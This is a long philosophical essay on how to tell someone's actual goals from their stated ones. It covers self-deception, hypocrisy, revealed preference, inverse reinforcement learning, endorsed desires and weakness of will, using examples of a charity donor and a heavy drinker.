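Some recent work on belief helps explain how she could deceive herself without a plan. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, argues that people automatically believe any claim they consider and go on believing it unless they then reject it. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes an experiment that Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published in 1993. Participants read a fictional police report, with the false details labeled as false, while distracted by another task. They still recommended shorter sentences when the false details excused the crime and longer ones when the false details made it look worse.

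If Mandelbaum is right, the donor comes to believe that she is saving lives whenever a friend at the gala thanks her for it. Her motive only needs to discourage her from making the effort to doubt it. But his theory also supports Davidson's view. The donor would believe that she was seeking social standing whenever that thought crossed her mind, so contradictory beliefs would be common.

In *Self-deception in the predictive mind*, Marchi and Newen (2022) describe four strategies by which people deceive themselves. They try to fit these strategies into predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and corrects its errors, and they treat motivation as a challenge for this project. If the brain works only to predict accurately, it is not obvious why people would prefer a comforting belief.

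### Believing that one believes

Perhaps the donor does not hold the flattering belief at all. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen, in *Self-Deception*, contrast Mele's view with that of Robert Audi, who thinks a self-deceived person sincerely professes the false belief without acquiring it. People can sincerely say what they do not believe because they can be wrong about what they believe.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser gives the example of a wife who has ample evidence that her husband is having an affair with her friend. She laughs off other people's concerns and tells herself he is faithful. Yet she avoids driving past the friend's house at times when he might be there. Funkhouser thinks this makes sense only if she believes he is cheating. She is mistaken about her own mind, because she thinks she believes he is faithful.

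The donor could make the same mistake about the charities. She sincerely says that the gala does as much good as any other cause. But when her aunt asks her to pick a charity for an anonymous bequest, she chooses Charity A without hesitating. Her choice suggests that she believed in Charity A all along and was wrong about her own opinion of the gala. People sometimes call this "belief in belief", although the phrase can also mean thinking that a belief would be good to have. The two can go together, because if she thinks a loyal supporter would believe in the gala, she may too readily assume that she does.

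This donor would react to the figures much as a knowing hypocrite would, because she already believes them. Unlike the hypocrite, though, she thinks she means what she says. An observer who saw only that the figures made no difference could not tell the two apart.

### Whether knowing hypocrites are rare

Statman's *Hypocrisy and self-deception* (1997) argues from the usefulness of self-deception to the conclusion that real hypocrites are hard to find. The argument runs roughly as follows, with the last premise left unstated:

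1. Hypocrites deceive others in order to further their own interests.
2. Deceiving society consciously and consistently defeats that purpose, because it takes constant effort and a single slip can expose it.
3. Hypocrites would serve their interests better by believing their own story.
4. People tend to end up believing what it serves them to believe.

It would follow that hypocrisy typically involves self-deception or leads to it, and that few people go on pretending knowingly for long.

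The first premise fits Valmont and the pretending donor, but not every knowing hypocrite. A parent who has lost her faith might still profess it because it comforts her children. She gains little by pretending, so an argument about what best serves selfish people does not show that she will come to believe again.

The second premise is true of someone who has to keep up an act everywhere and all the time. Most pretence is much more limited. A politician can feign piety on Sundays and drop it at home among people who know better. Valmont needs to fool Madame de Tourvel only until he has seduced her. The donor has to play her part for one evening a year, in front of friends who have no reason to check. She would also be hard to expose, because she is lying about her motives, and a gift to charity looks much the same whatever they are. The eight people in Tübingen who gave reasons for choosing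 pictures they had not chosen kept up their pretence for a few minutes with almost no effort.

One objection to the third premise is that people who believe their own story may act on it. A swindler who came to believe in his own investment scheme might put his savings into it. If the donor believed that she wanted to save as many lives as possible, she might read an evaluation, switch to Charity A and lose the standing that the gala brings her. Someone who knows she is pretending can stop before the pretence harms her too much. Statman could reply that a self-deceived donor would avoid reading the evaluation. This would protect her standing only if her bias, or some knowledge she keeps from herself, reliably steered her away from evidence that would make her switch.

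The fourth premise has some experimental support. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Someone who began by pretending could similarly come to believe the pretence and forget that they had ever pretended. Some evolutionary theorists argue that natural selection favoured self-deception because it makes people more persuasive.

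But a belief's usefulness does not make it easy to acquire. Franck, the Jew with forged papers, would be safer if he sincerely held the Nazi opinions he voices, because he would never give himself away by hesitating. But he has constant, unambiguous reminders of who he is and why he is lying. The donor's evidence about herself is much easier to interpret favorably. She gives money away, the charity saves some lives, and her friends keep telling her how generous she is. She may have known at her first gala that she had come to be seen, but by her tenth she may sincerely deny that this is why she comes.

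## What makes a goal someone's actual goal

Even if the donor's denial is sincere, her friends' approval may determine where her money goes. Whether her actual goal is to gain standing or to save lives then depends on what makes a goal hers. Her actual goal could be the one that best explains her choices, the one she would accept on reflection, or the one she sincerely says she has.

### What her choices reveal

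In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without assuming anything about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers the apples. The theory assumes only that she is consistent, meaning that she won't buy the pears on another day when she could afford the apples. Economists later showed that a shopper who meets a somewhat stronger condition behaves as if she ranked every basket of goods and bought the best one she could afford. A ranking inferred from choices alone is called a revealed preference.

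The donor could have given her $1,000 to Charity A, so she has revealed that she prefers to give it to the gala charity. That ranks two gifts, but it doesn't say what she likes about either. To get from the gift to a goal, an observer has to know what she thought each gift would achieve. Let *v* be the value she puts on saving one life, and *s* the value she puts on the standing she gains at the gala. If she knows the true figures, the gala is the better choice for her when

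*s* + 0.01*v* > 0.2*v*

which simplifies to *s* > 0.19*v*. Her gift then shows that the standing matters more to her than 0.19 of a life. It doesn't show that she cares nothing about lives. Now suppose she thinks the gala charity would save 0.3 lives with her money. The condition becomes *s* + 0.3*v* > 0.2*v*, which holds even if standing is worth nothing to her. Her gift could then be an honest mistake about means.

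Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's beliefs and desires together from her choices among many bets. But their methods require her choices to be thoroughly consistent, so they are poorly suited to a donor who may be weak-willed or self-deceived.

Amartya Sen raised a different objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". Economists often treated a person's choices as a guide to her own welfare. Sen thought this ignored commitment, which is choosing something you believe is worse for you than another available option. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill, you have sympathy rather than commitment, and stopping the torture makes you feel better. You have a commitment if the thought doesn't make you feel worse, but you believe the torture is wrong and are ready to act against it.

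Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. When asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. The reply would be fair if the first boy had wanted his friend to enjoy the large apple. His annoyance suggests that he wanted it himself and would have taken the small one out of politeness.

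The donor might likewise go to the gala only because she promised the organiser. She finds the evening dull and doesn't care what the other guests think of her. She makes the same choice as before, but her goal is not standing. A defender of revealed preference can answer that her "preference" is her ranking of the options after she has considered everything, including promises. Nothing she does could then refute the theory, but the theory would no longer identify her goal. Sen complained that economists could define a person's interests so that whatever he does furthers them.

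### Conduct that fits opposite goals

An observer might learn more by watching the donor for longer. Perhaps she never gives anonymously and skips any gala her friends don't attend. If standing explains and predicts the whole pattern, it is her operative goal, and someone who judges goals by choices alone would call it her actual goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not infer the person's goals from that knowledge alone. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behavior.

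One model of a person has two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she values it. The planner, *p*, turns those values into actions and includes all her skill, biases and false beliefs. If *π* is the full list of what she does in each situation, then *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows *π* and wants to find *R*.

Several pairs of planner and reward function produce the gala gift. The donor may value the gala gift at 1 and the gift to Charity A at 0, and have a competent planner that picks the option she values most. Or she may prefer the gift to Charity A, valuing it at 0 and the gala gift at −1, but have a perverse planner that always picks the option she values least. Or she may value both gifts at 0 and have a planner that sends the money to the gala regardless of what she values.

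Watching her in other situations would not rule out the odd pairs, because an observer can extend each of them to fit everything she does. If she gives to Charity A whenever nobody is looking, the competent donor values giving to Charity A when nobody is looking, and the perverse donor hates it. Any reward function fits her behavior, because some planner would ignore the reward function and produce that behavior anyway.

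This could matter a lot to someone trying to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that if the helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

People normally deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If a pair fits the donor's conduct, running its planner on its reward function produces a description of that conduct, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. The odd pairs are only slightly longer than that. For example, the pair in which the donor values nothing needs only a description of what she does and a statement that she does it whatever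 her values are. The odd pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit someone's conduct, we can reverse every value in the reward function and have the planner reverse them back before using them. The new pair produces the same conduct, and its description is only a few symbols longer.

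These results assume a reasonable programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and in a language designed to favor it, the sensible pair could have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones. They argue that it has to contain a detailed account of human bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while the odd pairs contain no such information.

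Critics object that the same argument would undermine physics. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always replace the laws with a single "law" that lists everything that happens. Yet preferring simpler explanations seems to work well in physics. The critics add that if something like goals and planning really does produce a person's conduct, a sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that conduct.

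The objection weakens the conjecture but doesn't solve the problem of reversed values. The two versions differ by a few symbols, and which is shorter can depend on the language. This hardly matters in physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, people can use either of two theories of gravity that always make the same predictions. But it matters very much to the donor whether a helper assumes she wants people to live or to die, even if both assumptions predict the same gifts.

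### What extra assumptions do

Since people agree fairly often about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. These "normative assumptions" concern which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behavior. An observer can rule out the perverse donor by assuming that nobody systematically does the opposite of what she wants, and the indifferent donor by assuming that people usually care about something.

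The harder choice is between two sensible explanations. One observer might put saving lives in the donor's reward function and treat the influence of her friends' approval as a bias in her planner. Another might count their approval among the things she values. Both would predict the same gifts every spring, but only the second would say that she gets what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show why more evidence about her gifts can't settle the observers' disagreement.

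Evidence about how a person decides might reveal their goal when the choice itself does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be calling because the cards make her likely to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence suggests he has the four tens. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but an observer who could see how she decided could tell which one she had.

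A real observer would have the hard problem of working out which processes in Alice's brain stand for the cards and which for Bob. In practice we would watch what she did when she already knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work, but only because we already make so many assumptions about people.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what conduct can reveal about people's values under three standard assumptions about how they act on them. The first is that people always choose the best option. The second is that they make mistakes but are more likely to choose better options. The third also allows for randomness but models it differently. Even under these assumptions, more than one reward function typically fits a person's behavior. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which ones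 fit, and how far a person's real decision-making can differ from the assumption before the inference goes wrong. They also describe work by Cao and colleagues (2021) showing that, for one kind of planner, combining evidence from several environments can narrow the possibilities.

This progress is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an observer still has to assume something about the planner to benefit from it. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the assumed planner was wrong, and smaller errors when it was closer to the truth. An observer who assumed that the donor always chooses what she values most would mistake every lapse of will for one of her goals. Much of the evidence suggests that people don't discount the future at the constant rate most models assume. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement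 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) is about such agents, who may plan to give to Charity A next year but prefer the gala when the day comes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies when a program learns people's planning and their values together from a single record of conduct. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the two in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

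### What she would endorse

The donor could help the observer by saying which of her desires she wants to act on. In a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as give to the gala, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but does not want to take the drug. If he also wanted the craving to lead him to take it, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

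Frankfurt imagines an addict who wants the drug, also wants to stay off it, and wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not really his own. Another addict, the "wanton", has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

Frankfurt was explaining free will and personhood, but his distinction suggests that a person's actual goals are their endorsed goals, the aims they accept on reflection as ones that should guide them. The weak-willed donor resembles the unwilling addict. She wants her concern for lives to decide where her money goes, so by this test saving lives is her actual goal even when she gives to the gala. The pretending donor is content to act on her wish for standing, so standing is her actual goal, regardless of what she tells her friends.

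The test is harder to apply to the self-deceived donor, because she has never considered whether she accepts the aim that motivates her. If someone told her the truth, she might be ashamed and start giving to Charity A, or she might decide that she likes the parties and that there is nothing wrong with wanting to be liked. Until then, perhaps no one, including her, knows what she endorses.

Another difficulty is that second-order desires are still desires. Gary Watson asked in "Free Agency" (1975) why they should represent what a person really wants any more than first-order desires do. If they need the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, and so on without end. If they don't need support, it is unclear why a first-order desire does. The donor may want to be moved by concern for lives only because she wants to admire herself, and she may or may not want to be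 moved by her desire for self-admiration.

Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of desires about desires by decisively identifying with one of them. Watson thought this arbitrary. Frankfurt later replied that someone who has checked her arithmetic can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that further checks would agree, and that the same holds for identifying with a desire. Watson preferred to identify a person with her judgements about what is worth doing, which need not be desires about desires.

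The comparison with arithmetic holds only if further reflection gives the same answer, which it may not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who argued with participants about which of two answers to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and found that some changed their minds. If the donor endorses saving lives after reading about Charity A and endorses friendship after a good party, an observer would need a reason to trust one endorsement over the other. An endorsement that stayed the same in both situations would be much better evidence of the donor's actual goal.

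### What she sincerely says

The simplest test of someone's goal is to take her at her word, and this test has some merit. Richard Moran and other philosophers have argued that a person does not normally find out what she intends by observing herself. When asked whether she intends to give to Charity A, she considers whether to give, and she makes up her mind by answering. An observer who contradicted her would be treating her decision as a prediction.

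But she can decide what to aim for without knowing what will motivate her when the invitation arrives. Her avowal is good evidence of her intentions but less reliable evidence of what explains her conduct, because research on how well people explain their own choices has had mixed results. It is also useless until someone has ruled out pretence, which requires evidence beyond what she says.

The tests disagree about some versions of the donor more than others.

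| Donor | What best explains her choices | What she would endorse on reflection | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Standing | Standing | Saving lives, insincerely |
| Self-deceived | Standing | Unclear until she learns why she goes | Saving lives, sincerely |
| Weak-willed | Standing on the day, saving lives when she plans ahead | Saving lives | Saving lives, sincerely |
| Mistaken about the charities | Saving lives, given what she believes | Saving lives | Saving lives, sincerely |

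The mistaken donor's goal is easy to identify, because all the tests give the same answer once the observer knows her beliefs. The pretending donor's goal is hard to identify only for someone who believes what she says. The main dispute is about the weak-willed and self-deceived donors, whose conduct suggests a different goal from the one they sincerely profess.

### Taking the side of one part

In a 2007 post, *Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses people who say they want to be more rational but behave as if they don't. A cynic may conclude that their behavior shows what they really want. Yudkowsky replies that it is at least controversial to equate a person's "real self" with her emotional impulses and subconscious pressures, excluding her moral reasoning and what she says. If that were her real self, he adds, we ought to call akrasia strength of will, because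 her real self would be getting its way.

Yudkowsky proposes that if part of a person says it wants to improve, others can ally with that part without assuming the person is a hypocrite. For example, a friend could help the weak-willed donor set up a standing order to Charity A without first proving that the part of her that wants the standing order is her real self.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which tells a high-minded story about decisions made from other motives. Yudkowsky replied that the causes of his actions might differ from what he supposed, but that the ideals he had chosen stayed the same, so he now had to enforce his decision. Hanson advised accepting that one's motives are less ideal than one wishes.

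Hanson and Yudkowsky may both be right about the donor, because Hanson is describing her operative goal and Yudkowsky her endorsed one. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that the endorsed goal is her only real one, because a wish for friends' approval can be as lasting and as much a part of her life as a moral conviction. His proposal also doesn't help with the pretending donor, who says the same things though no part of her wants to improve.

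Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) describes a toy agent with an unconscious part, the "master", which wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious part, the "slave", which controls what the agent says and does. The master can't act directly, so it steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing what the slave values as an end in itself. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory because great mathematicians have status. It might later give the slave a passion for philanthropy because that looks more promising, and the slave would notice only that its interests had changed.

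If the donor worked like this, she would honestly say that she wanted to save lives, because the part of her that speaks would want that. Wei Dai suggests that the model also explains why some people seek power for altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once they have it. The model leaves out weakness of will, so it fits the self-deceived donor better than the weak-willed one.

Wei Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences count:

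- Treat the agent as a whole. The master's goals are then the real ones, and the slave's are only means to them, much as a subroutine's task is only a means to what the whole program does.
- Count only the slave's preferences, because the slave is conscious and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave also runs things from day to day and could defeat the master, for instance by acting irreversibly on its altruism before the master removes it.
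- Find a compromise between the two, as if they were separate people.

Wei Dai's objection to counting only the slave is that its preferences keep changing, so what an observer found would depend on when they looked. One commenter replied that people often come to want things by chance and still want them on reflection. Someone who met her husband by accident doesn't love him any less for it. This seems right about chance but less reassuring about manipulation. The donor might reject her generosity if she learned that it existed only to raise her status, or she might be glad of it anyway. Wei Dai was unsure of the reason for a compromise, and a compromise does seem to assume that the master can have interests.

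The model may also make the unconscious too clever. Another commenter noted that torture wouldn't hurt if the master could withhold pain whenever pain damaged its plans. The commenter also identified the master with evolution, but what a trait evolved to do is a separate question from what the person who has it wants.

### Tendencies and preferences

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the compromise because he thinks the unconscious has tendencies but no preferences. A man on a diet may feel an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If the cookie weren't there, he would feel no urge to press a button that put one straight into his stomach. He would gladly press a button that removed his craving. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, however, would press a button that made him one and refuse to press one that took away the wish. He would also be angry if somebody distracted him until he missed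 the application deadline. Unlike the man's urge, the boy's wish would lead him to pursue the same result in many different situations.

This test is useful, but it doesn't always favor the conscious mind. A commenter pointed out that someone who craves heroin will invent new ways to get it, and Alexander conceded that the model was too simple. The commenter would still press a button that removed the craving, so the two halves of Alexander's test can give different answers. Alexander also admitted that conscious preferences have limited influence on daily life. Many people believe that helping others is the most important thing but give much less than half their income to charity.

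An observer could test the donor by seeing what she did if the gala closed. If she lost interest in charity events, her attendance was probably a habit or a response to the invitation. If she looked for another event where the same friends would see her give, her wish for standing would be guiding her conduct across situations, as a preference does. She might do this without ever admitting to the wish. She might also be happy to be rid of it, in which case it would guide her conduct without her endorsing it.

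The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suspects that people aim to be about as moral as their neighbours, a goal distinct from both social standing and saving as many lives as possible. If 15% of students cheat and get top marks, others feel it's unfair to miss out, even though most students are honest. A person can therefore sincerely condemn something and still do it because others seem to be getting away with it. People who care most about a rule may notice more violations of it, and so set their own standard too low.

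On this view, the donor may sincerely think it best to save as many lives as possible without ever having aimed to do what is best. She aims to be about as generous as her friends, who all give to the gala. Unlike a wish for standing, this aim would affect what she does in private. If she discovered that her friends secretly gave to Charity A, she might start secretly giving to it too, whereas a donor who wanted only their admiration would have no reason to. Schwitzgebel offered the idea as a suspicion about why moral campaigners seem to break their own rules so often, and his examples were anecdotes. The idea fits the donor's habits without making her a liar or a fool, though she is still mistaken if she says she is trying to save as many lives as she can.

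### Whether there is always an answer

All of this assumes that the donor has an actual goal. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argues that she need not have one, because a complete physical description of a person would contain particles and forces but no preferences. On this view, anyone who ascribes preferences to her is interpreting what she does, much as people interpret marks on paper as words. Others replied that some cases are clear. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set value and acts to close the gap, and hardly anyone would dispute what state it works towards.

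The donor is much more complicated than a thermostat, and we can interpret her for different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes this from a stance we take to learn someone's preferences so that we can satisfy them. Alexander has claimed that cynical and naive theories of a person's motives are equivalent. If two theories predict the same conduct, we can't choose between them by how well they predict, but someone who wants to help the donor still has to choose.

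Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives some support to the view that there is no fact about what someone's goal is, but less than it may seem to. It shows that conduct alone doesn't determine a goal. The two versions of Alice would play the same hand in the same way, but they reached the decision differently, so there was a fact about which one was playing. So even when we can't infer someone's goal from their conduct, they may have a definite goal that other evidence could reveal.

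The case for saying that there is no fact about the donor's actual goal would be much stronger if the disagreement remained once all the evidence was in. Suppose observers knew how she made her decisions, what she would do in any situation and what she would say after any amount of reflection. If some still called her wish for approval a goal and others a bias, and neither side had overlooked anything, it would be hard to see what they disagreed about except how to use the word "goal". The case would also be stronger if what she endorsed kept changing with the order of the questions and there was no reason to trust one answer over another.

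Evidence that her choices, decision-making and settled reflection all pointed to the same aim would count against the view that there is no fact about which goal is her actual one. So would evidence that she kept track of her friends' opinions when choosing where to give and used what she learned to find new ways to impress them. Her standing with them would then be a definite operative goal, even if she would disown it on reflection. In many supposed cases of "no fact", a person may likewise have one goal that explains her conduct and another that she endorses. The difficulty may then come from insisting that only one of them can be her actual goal.

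## Weakness of will or a hidden preference

A man who drinks heavily most evenings and says he wants to stop may be weak-willed, or he may prefer to drink. The gala donor raises the same question, but philosophers and economists have argued more about people like the drinker, and researchers have run experiments on such people.

### Davidson's puzzle

Some philosophers doubt that weakness of will is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that R. M. Hare thought a judgement like "I ought to stop" serves to settle what to do, so anyone who sincerely makes it will act on it if he can. A drinker who says it and keeps drinking either can't stop or doesn't mean it. If he doesn't mean it, he is using "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, and is only reporting that most people would tell him to stop.

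These two options seem too few. J. L. Austin described being tempted to take two portions of a dessert cut into one portion per guest. He might take them calmly, without losing control of himself, and still act against his principles.

In a 1970 essay, Donald Davidson said he was certain that people act against their better judgement, but he also explained why it looks impossible. Applied to the drinker, his puzzle consists of three claims:

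1. If the drinker wants to stay sober tonight more than he wants to drink, and believes he is free to do either, then he will stay sober if he intentionally does either.
2. If he judges that it would be better to stay sober, then he wants to stay sober more than he wants to drink.
3. Sometimes he intentionally drinks, although he judges that it would be better to stay sober and believes that he could.

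Each claim is plausible, but they don't seem to fit together. The second implies that his judgement gives him a stronger desire to stay sober, and the first implies that he acts on that desire. If both are true, what the third describes can't happen.

Davidson's solution is to distinguish two judgements. The drinker notices that wine would cheer him up, but also that he has to work in the morning. He can weigh these considerations and conclude that, given everything he has considered, staying sober is better. Davidson thinks the drinker has so far judged only what his reasons support, and has yet to judge, without qualification, that staying sober is better. The encyclopedia compares the drinker to the detective Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

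The second claim is about the unqualified judgement. If the drinker in the third claim has made only the qualified judgement, all three claims can be true. Davidson still considers the drinker irrational for breaking the principle that people should do what they judge best on all the reasons available to them.

Michael Bratman objects with the example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Unlike Poirot, Sam doesn't seem to be hesitating over his verdict, so Davidson's solution doesn't cover him.

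Alfred Mele can account for Sam because he rejects the second claim. He thinks the strength of a person's desire for something may not match how much he values it, partly because rewards that seem close affect him more than he thinks they should. This seems the better account of the drinker, who has the wine in front of him now but would benefit from abstaining only tomorrow. But if his desires diverge too far from his judgement, it becomes less clear that he is acting freely, and he starts to look like Hare's drinker who can't stop.

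### Caplan's case for a hidden preference

The economist Bryan Caplan takes the other of Hare's two options. In a post on Econlib (2007), he argues that much, and perhaps most, of what people say about their self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. He imagines a man who has lost his wife and children because of his drinking and sincerely prefers alcohol to them. If the man says "I was such a fool!", people will pity him a little. If he says he likes whiskey better than his family, they will be horrified. He can keep drinking either way, so he has good reason to sound repentant.

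In a 2018 Econlib post, Caplan compared "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means the speaker would rather do something else. He suggested that perhaps 95% of alcoholics simply value drink more than their families.

The theory behind these remarks comes from *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006), which defends the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's view that mental illness is a myth. Economists explain a consumer's choices by his preferences and his budget constraint, the limit on what he can have or do. Caplan argues that a physical disease tightens the constraint. Someone with flu, for example, can't walk as fast as usual. In Caplan's view, alcoholism doesn't change a man's options and is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods.

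Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. If a man puts down his glass when someone points a gun at him, he was able to stay sober all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man, by contrast, can't walk even at gunpoint. Caplan adds that much milder incentives affect drinkers, citing research in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users quit completely for a moderate payment.

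Caplan claims less about the drinker in his article than in his blog posts. In the article, he allows that economic models of inner conflict might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, and denies only that they fit a hard-core addict who wants to be left alone with his habit. A drinker who says he wants to stop could belong to either group, depending on whether he means it. Caplan therefore needs the argument about social desirability to show that the drinker doesn't mean it.

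### What a gun can show

The gun test is good evidence that the drinker is able to stop. But a weak-willed drinker acts freely by definition, so he would put down his glass too. The test can rule out compulsion, but it can't distinguish weakness from preference. Mele's account suggests that the threat would work on a weak-willed drinker because a gun to his head is at least as immediate as the wine.

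Research on paying people to stop drinking is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view. If a man drinks because he values alcohol more than his family, it is odd that a moderate sum of money can make him stop. The likelier explanation seems to be that a prompt, certain reward influences him more than a distant loss, though he may value the money more than his family. Caplan could answer that no single drink will make a man lose his family, so each evening he weighs his pleasure against a small extra risk. That may well be true, but then his drinking shows only that he prefers that evening's drink to a slightly lower risk of losing his family, not that he prefers alcohol to his family.

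A commenter on a Scott Alexander blog post raised another objection to Caplan's test. A man with a broken foot would climb stairs if someone held a gun to his head, so by that test he isn't injured and just prefers not to climb them. The commenter was defending people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who could stop washing their hands at gunpoint, but the objection also applies to drinkers.

One answer can be drawn from Caplan, who says that physical sickness always changes what people are able to do. The man with the broken foot can't climb the stairs at his normal speed even under threat, but the drinker can stay sober at gunpoint.

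This answer is reasonable as far as speed goes, but people with broken feet mostly avoid stairs because climbing them hurts. Caplan could reply that a broken foot puts painless climbing out of a person's reach, just as his article treats "not-sneezing" as a good that a cold puts out of reach. But then a drinker could say that addiction has put an evening without cravings out of his reach, even at gunpoint. Whether the drinker has a preference or a constraint would then depend on how we describe his options.

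Alexander attacked the distinction in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, although he agreed that genetics and neurobiology alone can't prove Caplan wrong. In his reply, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan said he would be delighted if more people recognised this.

### Whether the two theories differ

Alexander had earlier argued that the dispute is empty. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) contrasts two theories of weakness of will. On the "Naive Theory", the drinker really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes over his actions. On the "Cynic's Theory", which Alexander attributes to Caplan, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind takes over his thoughts and makes him believe he wants to stop.

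Alexander points out that the mechanism is the same in both theories. The drinker's unconscious mind determines what he does, and his conscious mind determines what he tells himself and other people. The theories differ only in which of the two preferences to call real and sympathise with. Alexander chooses the conscious one, because conscious minds can reason, hold moral views and have experiences.

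The choice can matter politically. One of his examples is a wealthy woman who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but won't give up her gas-guzzling SUV and is usually too lazy to recycle. Someone who identifies her with her convictions could see a fuel tax as helping her to do what she wants, while someone who identifies her with her conduct could see it as a penalty for doing so.

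The equivalence is convincing only if the cynic thinks the drinker has deceived himself. Caplan's drunk "won't admit" that he prefers alcohol, which suggests that he is a knowing hypocrite. Alexander rejects this version because he has never caught himself planning to fool people about how much he likes browsing Reddit. He replaces it with one in which people believe their own signals because sincere signals are more effective. That may be an improvement on Caplan's theory, but it is a different theory. A pretending drinker, a self-deceived drinker and a weak-willed drinker should all behave differently.

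Someone who wants to change but lacks the willpower should behave differently in private from someone who only pretends to want to. Alexander reports that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that some of them worked. He adds that people on diets don't generally take out the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and that they feel guilty if they do. Someone who only pretended to want to stop drinking would have no reason to make secret efforts, since they would impress nobody. He would pour himself a drink when his visitors left and enjoy it.

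Reports of secret efforts are weak evidence, because reporting an effort gives it an audience. Alexander admits that he could be lying to make himself look good. He says his argument depends on readers having had the same experience, or having caught someone else struggling when that person thought they were alone. A wife who discovered that her husband had been pouring his whiskey down the sink at night would have better evidence than if he had told her about it.

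If the secret efforts are real, they also count against Alexander's equivalence. Trying a technique is an action, and the techniques that worked changed what he did with his time. If his unconscious mind preferred Reddit and determined all his actions, it is hard to see why he would have tried any techniques, or why any of them worked. His conscious wish to study must therefore have controlled his conduct at least some of the time. The cynical and naive theories can then disagree about how often and under what conditions this happens. Observers can investigate that without deciding which part of a person is his real self, a label that Yudkowsky thinks cynics apply too readily to impulses.

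A self-deceived drinker might make just enough effort to go on believing that he wants to stop. He would prefer methods that don't work and find a reason to abandon any that do. A weak-willed drinker would also fail often, but he would welcome a method that worked, especially if someone offered it in the morning, when he didn't want a drink.

### Paying for restraint

Economists call such a method a commitment device if it restricts a person's later choices or makes some of them less attractive. A weak-willed person who knows he is weak has a reason to want one, while a pretender has a reason to avoid one unless other people are watching and the burden on him is small.

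Caplan thinks the market has already tested this. On the website StickK, people can pledge money they will lose if they break a promise to themselves, so a smoker could agree to pay $100 for every pack he smokes. Caplan noted on Econlib (2014) that users had about $17 million at stake, which he called impressive for a start-up but an abject failure by national standards. He asks how much a smoker can care about quitting if he won't put up with a weekly cheek swab to check for nicotine. He concludes there isn't much demand for self-control.

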